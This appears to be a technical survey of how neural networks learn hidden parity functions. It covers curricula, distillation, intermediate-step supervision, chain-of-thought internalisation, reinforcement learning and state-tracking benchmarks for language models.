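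Suppose there are 1,000 bits and the threshold is 375 +1s. If each bit is +1 with probability one quarter, an input contains about 250 +1s, with a standard deviation of about 14, so practically every example follows the first parity. Uniform inputs contain about 500 +1s, so practically all of them follow the second. Whatever the network learns in the first phase is useless in the second phase. Cornacchia and Mossel prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of phases, there is some mixture that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of polynomial size fails to learn, if the second subset grows with d. They conjecture that changing the bias gradually would solve the problem, because the network would then train on inputs with every proportion of +1s.

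Cornacchia and Mossel acknowledge that their method needs a source of labelled examples with any chosen bias, while most practitioners have a fixed data set. Selecting sparse examples (those with few entries of −1) from an existing pool avoids this requirement, but a pool of uniform inputs contains almost none. For 100 uniform bits, fewer than one input in a million has at most 25 entries of −1.

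### Shorter versions of a long computation

A curriculum can also start with shorter tasks instead of biased inputs. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes one for sparse parity, in which the network learns the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, then of the first three and so on. Each task adds one bit to the previous parity. But producing the labels requires knowing which bits are relevant, so this kind of curriculum can only teach a network a rule that is already known.

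Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study a harder relative of parity in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. The input lists k rearrangements of N items, and the target function contains k more that are hidden. The learner must follow one item through all 2k rearrangements, alternating between hidden and listed, and report where it ends up. A transformer with log₂k + 1 layers can represent the task, but an SQ algorithm that sees only full-length examples needs either exponentially many queries in k or precision exponential in k.

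Adding shorter examples removes the exponential scaling. For k = 8, the training data would contain chains of length 1, 2, 4 and 8. Chains of length 1 show each hidden rearrangement separately, so the first layer can learn them. Each later layer joins two chains that the network can already follow, which doubles the length it can handle. Wang and colleagues prove that with such a mix of lengths, gradient descent learns the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k.

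The same guarantee holds if the network sees all the lengths mixed together from the start. The order of the examples is therefore not essential when the easier cases make up a reasonable share of the data. In the sparse parity experiments, order mattered most when those cases were rare.

### Curricula from a larger network

Sometimes an easier version of the task arises without anyone designing it. In *distillation*, a small student network trains on the outputs of a larger teacher network. In *progressive distillation*, the student trains on the outputs of a series of checkpoints, copies of the teacher saved during its training, instead of only those of the finished teacher.

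Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on a parity of 6 bits out of 100. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed at chance for almost 10 million steps and then rose to 100% over about a million more. The researchers trained the student for a million steps on the outputs of one checkpoint from this period, then switched to the finished teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy when the checkpoint came from the middle of the rise (10.2 million steps), but not when it came from the beginning (9.7 million) or the end (10.8 million).

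Halfway through the rise, the teacher's outputs correlate with each of the six relevant bits. These correlations fade as the teacher improves, because a perfect teacher outputs the parity, which is uncorrelated with any single bit. The student therefore learns more from a teacher that is often wrong than from a perfect one. Panigrahi and colleagues sharpened the teacher's outputs until they were almost plain yes/no labels, so the benefit does not come from extra information about how confident the teacher is.

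They prove a matching result for large batches and a student of width about 2^k. If the student also learns from one well-timed checkpoint of the teacher, about 2^k·d²/ε² examples are enough for a loss of ε. A student that learns only from the finished teacher needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, provided the teacher is accurate enough. For k = 6 bits out of d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 64 million examples with the checkpoint and 10 billion without it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

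The student learns the parity from a teacher that first had to find it with 500 times as many hidden units, so the method does not reduce the computation needed to discover the parity. It also depends on saving checkpoints and choosing a good one.

A finished teacher still contains the missing information in its hidden layer. Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, first train the student's hidden layer to match random combinations of the teacher's hidden units, then train the whole student on the teacher's output. The combinations correlate with the relevant bits because the teacher has larger weights on those bits. On the same 6-of-100 task, with networks of the same widths, this worked about as well as progressive distillation with a carefully chosen checkpoint, while ordinary distillation failed even after 2 million examples. The method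 needs access to the teacher's internal values but not to its training history.

### Repeating a small training set

Transformers can also learn parity faster if they begin with only part of the data. Paren trained them on a tenth of an 80,000-example data set for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of training, and on all of it afterwards. Using the smaller set for 90% of training worked best. A random tenth of the examples is no easier than the rest, although the schedule resembles a curriculum.

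In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained one-hidden-layer networks on a parity of 6 bits out of 20, using either all 1,048,576 possible inputs or a random 16,384 of them. Training took 1,500 steps on the smaller set and more than 2,000 on the full set. Every step used the entire set, so each step on the smaller set also took much less computation, and the total saving was about a hundredfold. Noise between batches cannot explain the faster training, because there were no separate batches.

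Accidental bias in the inputs cannot explain the difference either. In a random sample of 16,384 examples, the mean of a bit typically differs from zero by about 0.008, which for k = 6 gives a covariance of around 3 × 10⁻¹¹. The speed-up remained when Liu and colleagues chose small sets in which every bit averaged exactly zero. It also remained when they used random labels in the first phase and then switched to the full set with correct labels.

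Random labels contain no information about S, so their benefit must come from a change in the network. In a small sample, any hidden unit correlates with the labels somewhat by chance, which makes the output weights grow. Larger output weights increase the gradient that reaches the first layer, where the network has to find the relevant bits. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simplified network with one hidden unit and a parity of two bits. With 1,000 input bits, 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 1, the output weight initially grows by about 0.03 per step, compared with 0.001 on the full distribution, ignoring constants.

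If this explanation is right, better settings should work as well as a small training set. In the 20-bit experiments, smaller initial weights in the first layer and larger ones elsewhere closed the gap completely, and separate learning rates for the two layers greatly reduced it. However, finding those settings took a broad search, while training on the small set worked across a wider range of initial weight scales.

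## Training on intermediate steps

*Intermediate supervision* trains a network on the correct partial results of a computation as well as on the final answer. This adds labels, whereas a curriculum changes the inputs the network sees. If a language model writes out the partial results before answering, they form a *chain of thought*.

Suppose the target is the parity of 10 bits among 30. If the training data give only the final answer, the learner must find the right subset among 30,045,015, and a nearly right subset predicts no better than chance on uniformly random inputs. The same parity can be computed as a chain of nine two-bit XORs. If the training data also include the result of every XOR, the learner can check each of the nine choices separately. The first XOR combines two of the 30 bits, which allows 435 pairs. Each result becomes a value that later steps can use, so the ninth XOR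 combines two of 38 values, which allows 703 pairs. The nine steps have 5,079 candidate pairs in total. These figures count candidates and are not running times.

### Parities of line drawings

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this difference on sets of k images. Each image was 28 × 28 pixels and contained one straight line that sloped up or down. The label for each set was the parity of the number of downward lines. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, gave each image a score, and a second network combined the k scores into an answer.

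End-to-end training used only the parity label. The alternative added a second loss that compared each image's score with the true slope of its line. With this second loss, the networks quickly reached a good solution for every number of images tested, in runs of 2,500 iterations. End-to-end training ran for 20,000 iterations, but it worked only for one or two images and failed completely for three or more.

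Each half of the task is easy by itself, but the combined task is hard because raising one image's score can help or hurt, depending on the slopes in the other images, and the two effects nearly cancel on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian inputs, with a random linear rule in place of the slope. Ignoring constants, the variance of the gradient across rules is at most G²·(k·log d/d)^(k/2), where k is the number of images and d is the number of pixels per image. For 784 pixels, the factor after G² falls from about 0.09 for one image to 0.001 for four.

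The theorem does not specify the constants, so it shows only a trend. The researchers also measured the gradients of the actual network at its starting weights. With three or more images, the signal was extremely small compared with the noise. The failure in an earlier experiment of the same kind was attributed to local minima, but these measurements suggest that the cause is uninformative gradients.

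### Why a two-bit step is easy to find

Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in 2022 that a recurrent network can efficiently learn tasks that break down into polynomially many simple steps, each depending on a bounded number of earlier results, if the training sequences include the correct result of every step. This holds even for tasks the network could not learn from final answers alone, such as computing the parity of an unknown subset of the input bits.

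Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a one-layer transformer learning a parity of k bits, with k proportional to d. The intermediate steps form a binary tree. For k = 16, eight steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, four combine those results, two combine the next, and the last gives the answer. Without these steps, gradient descent with small worst-case errors stays near chance for polynomially many updates, much as the statistical query (SQ) results imply. Training on them lets the transformer learn the parity in a single update. This assumes *teacher forcing*, in which the network is given the correct results of earlier steps during training rather than its own. If it must build on its own results, the proof requires additional data to check those results.

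The transformer is heavily simplified. Its attention depends only on positions, and a fixed function φ replaces the trainable ReLU network. Bits are written as +1 and −1, and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1 and φ(0) = −1, so φ turns the average of two bits into their product, which is their XOR. Because XOR is built in, training only has to find which two positions to average.

At the start of training, attention is uniform over the m available positions, and the average t of their values is close to zero. Near zero, φ(t) is roughly −1 + ct² for some constant c, and t² contains the product of every pair of positions. The correct result of the step is the product of one pair, which has zero correlation with the product of any other pair. The gradient therefore favours exactly the two correct positions, with a signal of order 1/m².

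A longer product needs a higher power of the average. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar transformer that the signal from a product of r bits is of order 1/m^r, where m is the number of positions. Detecting it takes about m^(2(r−1)) examples. With 30 positions, that is 900 examples for two bits and 729 million for four, ignoring constants and logarithms.

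### Removing the steps one at a time

Writing out steps makes a model slower, because it has to run once for each piece of text it produces. In 2024, Deng and colleagues trained language models on arithmetic with written steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training data. The models learned to give the answer directly, even for multiplications that models trained without the steps had failed to learn. Two papers from 2026 prove that this approach, called *internalisation*, works for hidden parities.

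Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, use running parities as steps. If S = {2, 5, 7, 9}, the steps are x₂, then the parity of x₂ and x₅, and so on up to the full parity. Training has k phases, and each phase after the first removes the earliest remaining step:

| Phase | Results that follow the input | Parity to produce directly from the input |
|---|---|---|
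| 1 | all four | x₂ |
| 2 | the last three | x₂ and x₅ |
| 3 | the last two | x₂, x₅ and x₇ |
| 4 | only the answer | x₂, x₅, x₇ and x₉ |

In phase 1 the network also learns to write the later steps, each from the one before it and one new bit.

The network is a one-layer transformer, simplified so that its first output is Z(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d). Each bit xᵢ is 0 or 1, and Z is a fixed zigzag function that equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones, and is linear in between.

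A short calculation shows why each phase is easy. Suppose phase 3 begins with weights of 1 on bits 2 and 5 and 0 elsewhere, and let uᵢ be the change in weight i during the phase. The output already equals the parity of x₂ and x₅, and it must now flip whenever x₇ is 1. As long as the sum of the terms uᵢxᵢ stays between 0 and 1, the zigzag is straight over that range, and the squared error is exactly

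(u₁x₁ + … + u_dx_d − x₇)².

This is ordinary linear regression, which gradient descent handles well. The weight on bit 7 rises to 1, while the other changes return to 0. Phase 10 would be no harder than phase 3, because each phase requires finding only one new bit. If training instead began with the whole parity and all weights at zero, the first update would change every weight by the same amount, because no single bit correlates with the answer.

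Tsilivis and colleagues prove that about d³ fresh examples and on the order of d updates per phase are enough, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For 100 bits, that is about a million examples per phase. The final network is correct on every possible input. The proof rounds the weights to whole numbers after each phase, although experiments succeeded without rounding.

### Removing a whole level at a time

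Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, keep Kim and Suzuki's binary tree and remove an entire level at once. A parity of k bits then takes log₂ k stages and a transformer with log₂ k layers. For k = 16, training goes as follows:

1. With all the steps visible, the first layer learns to combine the relevant bits in pairs.
2. Zeros replace the eight lowest results. The first layer still computes them internally, and the second layer learns to combine them into four.
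3. Zeros replace those four results too, and the third layer learns to produce the next two.
4. Only the answer remains as a target, and the fourth layer learns to compute it from the last two results.

Each stage uses one update on a fresh batch of slightly more than d² examples. Rounding keeps the finished layers from changing later. The zeros stand in for the missing steps, so the network can use those positions to store intermediate results while still answering in a single pass.

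The proof depends on several prescribed parts, including fixed gates that assign each layer to one level of the tree and a mask that restricts which positions a step can attend to. These parts depend on the layout of the steps and not on S, so they do not reveal the subset.

The positive theorem and Kim and Suzuki's lower bound can apply under the same conditions, since both allow gradient errors slightly smaller than 1/d². For errors of that size, the lower bound requires batches of more than d⁹ examples, which the positive theorem also permits. Training with the intermediate steps then succeeds for any errors within this limit, while some errors can keep training without the steps near chance.

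Huang and colleagues also trained a simplified four-layer transformer on the parity of 16 out of 30 bits, which can be chosen in more than 145 million ways. The loss jumped whenever a level disappeared, then quickly returned to nearly zero. By the end, the network answered from the input bits alone with 100% accuracy. In each layer, attention concentrated on the two values that each step had to combine.

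The intermediate steps don't expand what the network can represent in either theorem. In the calculation for the one-layer transformer, the final weights are 1 on the bits in S and 0 elsewhere, followed by a zigzag. This is essentially the construction from the first section of this report, and anyone who knew S could have written it down before training began. End-to-end training lacked a path to those weights. The steps provided one, because each phase ended close enough to the next target for the gradient to be useful.

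Removing steps can still fail if the network has not learned to compute them internally. Li and colleagues point out that hiding one level of the tree can turn a two-bit step into a four-bit one. In the earlier case, this raises the number of examples from 900 to 729 million. The proof by Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because a trained layer already supplies the hidden results. Li and colleagues instead train a model's internal states to match the missing steps. On their benchmark of logic problems, this produced answers 54.4 times faster than writing out the steps, with comparable accuracy.

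### What internalised networks lose

The theorems assume that the part of the network that performs XOR is fixed. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers closer to the usual design, mostly with four layers, to keep a running sum of 15, 20 or 25 numbers modulo q. They ran each setting with 30 random starts and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%. Training succeeded with written steps and often with internalisation, but failed with final answers alone.

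Some runs succeeded with a single layer, so the network does not need one layer for each step it has learned to do internally. For a fixed number of weights, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones.

Networks had more trouble internalising the prime moduli q = 11 and q = 13 than q = 14, 15 or 16. One possible reason is that a remainder modulo 12 splits into remainders modulo 3 and 4, which the network can track separately, whereas a remainder modulo 11 does not split. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent the task with a width proportional to the sum of these factors, which is 7 for q = 12 and 11 for q = 11, but they only conjecture that this explains the difference in training.

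Internalised networks were also less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. When the test numbers had an unusually large or small total, many of them failed, while networks that wrote out their steps lost little accuracy. Accuracy on such inputs fell gradually as the steps were removed. A network could therefore answer correctly on the training distribution without having learned the exact rule.

Training may not need a strict order of phases. In further experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples with different numbers of written steps and included a hint about the answer's length. The same network learned both to answer directly and to write out every step, and it handled unfamiliar inputs better when it wrote the steps.

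### Full parity and imperfect supervision

Intermediate steps also improve the guarantee for full parity, where there is no hidden subset. When the network writes running parities, Lintilhac and Shaikh's error bound grows roughly linearly with d instead of exponentially. Each step is then a two-bit parity, and the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances at each step. The growth is not exactly linear because some terms in the single-step bound also depend on d.

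Intermediate steps can help even when some final labels are wrong. Tsilivis and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network to compute the parity of 12 out of 25 input bits, with 10% of the final labels wrong. They gave it the running parities as extra inputs, then replaced these with zeros, one at a time. The network learned to predict the parity from the original bits alone, whereas direct training failed. There are only 5.2 million possible 12-bit subsets, few enough for a computer to test them all, so the experiment does not show that the method works on large noisy parities. It also does not test the effect of errors in the intermediate steps, because the running parities were always correct.

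Learning can be hard even from correct intermediate steps if the steps come from different rules. Joshi and colleagues study repeated threshold rules, which are hard to learn from final answers alone but easy to learn if every training example shows the steps of the same rule. They prove that learning can become hard again if two rules always reach the same answer by different steps and the input determines which rule supplies the steps. This is true even if every example is labeled with the source of its steps.

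The construction uses one rule whose steps are trivial when the answer is 0 and another whose steps are trivial when the answer is 1. Each rule contributes only the examples on which its steps are trivial, so the written steps add no information beyond the answers.

Worked examples drawn at random from a slowly growing number of unlabelled sources can be equally hard to learn from, although a small set from any one source would be enough. The problem is tractable if the learner can choose examples in rounds and receive steps from a single source within each round. It can then focus on examples its earlier predictors got wrong and combine the predictors at the end. The number of worked examples it needs from each source does not depend on the desired accuracy.

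These are worst-case results. For noisy parity, Joshi and colleagues show that mixed steps can provide enough information to learn the target even if the learner cannot tell which source a new input would belong to.

### Learning without supplied steps

Reinforcement learning seems to let a model learn without worked solutions. The model produces its own outputs, and training makes those with high reward more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to supply the intermediate steps.

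Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer still faces the original difficulty on a hidden parity. Let y be the correct answer and a the model's answer, both +1 or −1, so that the reward is (1 + ya)/2. The average update then depends on the target only through the correlation between y and functions determined by the current model. This is the same quantity as in the variance theorem, so the update barely depends on which parity is the target, even if the model writes steps before answering. Reinforcement learning is more promising when earlier training has made useful steps reasonably likely.

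A long chain also makes success rare. If each of n steps is right with probability p, the whole chain is right with probability pⁿ. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* deals with this by showing the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewarding it for completing the rest. The next time the model gets the same example, it sees less of the solution if it did well and more if it did badly.

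The paper tests this on a chain of parities. For each of 16 input bits, the model outputs an arbitrary bit, then the parity of that bit, the input bit and the previous parity. A random output of the right length is correct about once in 65,536 attempts. If the model is given all but the last pair of output bits, it succeeds about half the time. Once it has learned to complete that pair, it can train on the last two pairs.

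With 1,024 training examples, the language model Llama 3.2 1B learned the task in under 700 iterations. Ordinary training on complete solutions followed by standard reinforcement learning left the reward at 0.1, the amount given for just writing the right number of bits. An older method that also revealed partial solutions, but did not adapt to the model's progress, reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

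This method still needs a complete solution for every training example, but it uses the solutions as starting points for exploration instead of as text to copy. The training set in the experiment was deliberately small. Each new parity involves only three bits, so copying complete solutions might have worked with more data. The method gave no benefit for models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types.

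Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed a measure called *globality* in 2024 to predict which tasks need intermediate steps. It is the smallest number of input positions that together give noticeable information about the answer, when the learner also knows how often each symbol occurs. For the parity of k bits among many, the globality is k. With running parities as intermediate steps, each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, so the globality is 2. They propose that, without intermediate steps, transformers can learn a task efficiently only if its globality stays bounded as inputs grow. Lintilhac and Shaikh note that the general claim is still a conjecture.

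Full parity has a globality of 0 because the number of 1s determines the answer. High globality is therefore not the reason transformers have trouble with it. The sensitivity and sharpness results discussed earlier are more relevant.

### Measurements of language models

The mistakes that large language models make in counting and arithmetic show how reliably trained models apply the rules. These mistakes do not directly measure what gradient descent can learn from scratch, because the models have already seen a great deal of text about both subjects.

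*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports January 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without tools. The model gave the correct parity for every string of up to four bits but answered that 11000 has an odd number of 1s. The measure stops at the first error, so this result does not show that the model was usually wrong on five-bit strings. On another task, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, still often misjudged whether a short string of parentheses was balanced.

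*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) later introduced *StateBench*, a benchmark with far longer sequences and four levels of difficulty. In the first level, a program sets each variable once. In the second, it can overwrite variables. In the third, it can update a variable from its own value, as in x = x + 5, and in the fourth, variables can exchange values. Parity and modular counting belong to the third level.

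The proprietary models tested, from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families, did well on the first two levels. Their accuracy on the other two fell sharply as the sequences grew longer, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. The benchmark allows sequences of up to about 64,000 updates.

A small error rate per update could explain much of a decline like this. A model that gets each update right 99.99% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would finish 10,000 updates correctly only 37% of the time, and 64,000 updates less than 0.2% of the time.

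The paper also reports results for models trained directly on these tasks. Models with recurrent layers stayed accurate on much longer inputs at the first three levels, while transformers did not even at the first. Some recurrent models succeeded at the third level without negative eigenvalues, which a theorem by Grazzi and colleagues seemed to rule out. The theorem assumes exact multiplication, but rounding can create the alternation that parity needs.

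Written steps help only if the model uses them. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (October 2026) tests whether models can track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps. In one condition, the prompt contains a partial solution with one arrangement changed. A model that relies on the written steps should continue from the changed arrangement. Larger models followed the written steps more, with or without post-training, which is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

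The format of the steps also mattered. In early trials with five unlabelled boxes, small models got almost no steps right. The final version used four numbered boxes and repeated both the swap and the full arrangement at every step.

Code avoids the problem in a different way, since a one-line program can count the 1s in a string of any length. *The Deterministic Horizon* (June 2026) argues that extended reasoning eventually fails on tasks of this kind and that models should then hand the work to a tool. It tested twelve models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1 (both 2025), on tasks such as following a simple machine through 100 transitions. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so the limits reported for them are lower bounds. Sato adds that tools do not remove all errors, because a model may not call one when it should or may misuse the result.

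### What the steps give away

One objection to step supervision is that it gives the learner the algorithm, and with running parities this is almost literally true. Two neighbouring results differ exactly when the newly added bit is 1, so a learner can compare that difference with each input bit in turn. A wrong bit has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the difference in all of 20 random examples. For a parity of 10 bits among 30, 20 worked examples are almost certain to reveal the whole subset.

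Yet final answers reveal the subset S nearly as quickly, since Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 30 correctly labelled examples to find it. A program could find S this way, write out the running parities and train the network on them, without anyone supplying the rule. When the labels are correct, the steps mainly put information already in the data into a form that gradient descent can use.

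The objection is stronger when some final labels are wrong. Gaussian elimination then fails, and no known efficient algorithm can recover a long parity from the labels alone. Whoever writes the correct steps must already know the subset of bits that determines the parity, so the steps give the network information it could not feasibly have learned from the labels.

Often the rule is already known, and the aim is to get a network to carry it out. For a modular sum, for example, the running totals are easy to write down. Training on these steps requires an extra label for each partial result. The network also answers more slowly if it keeps writing out its steps, or less reliably on unfamiliar inputs if it stops writing them.
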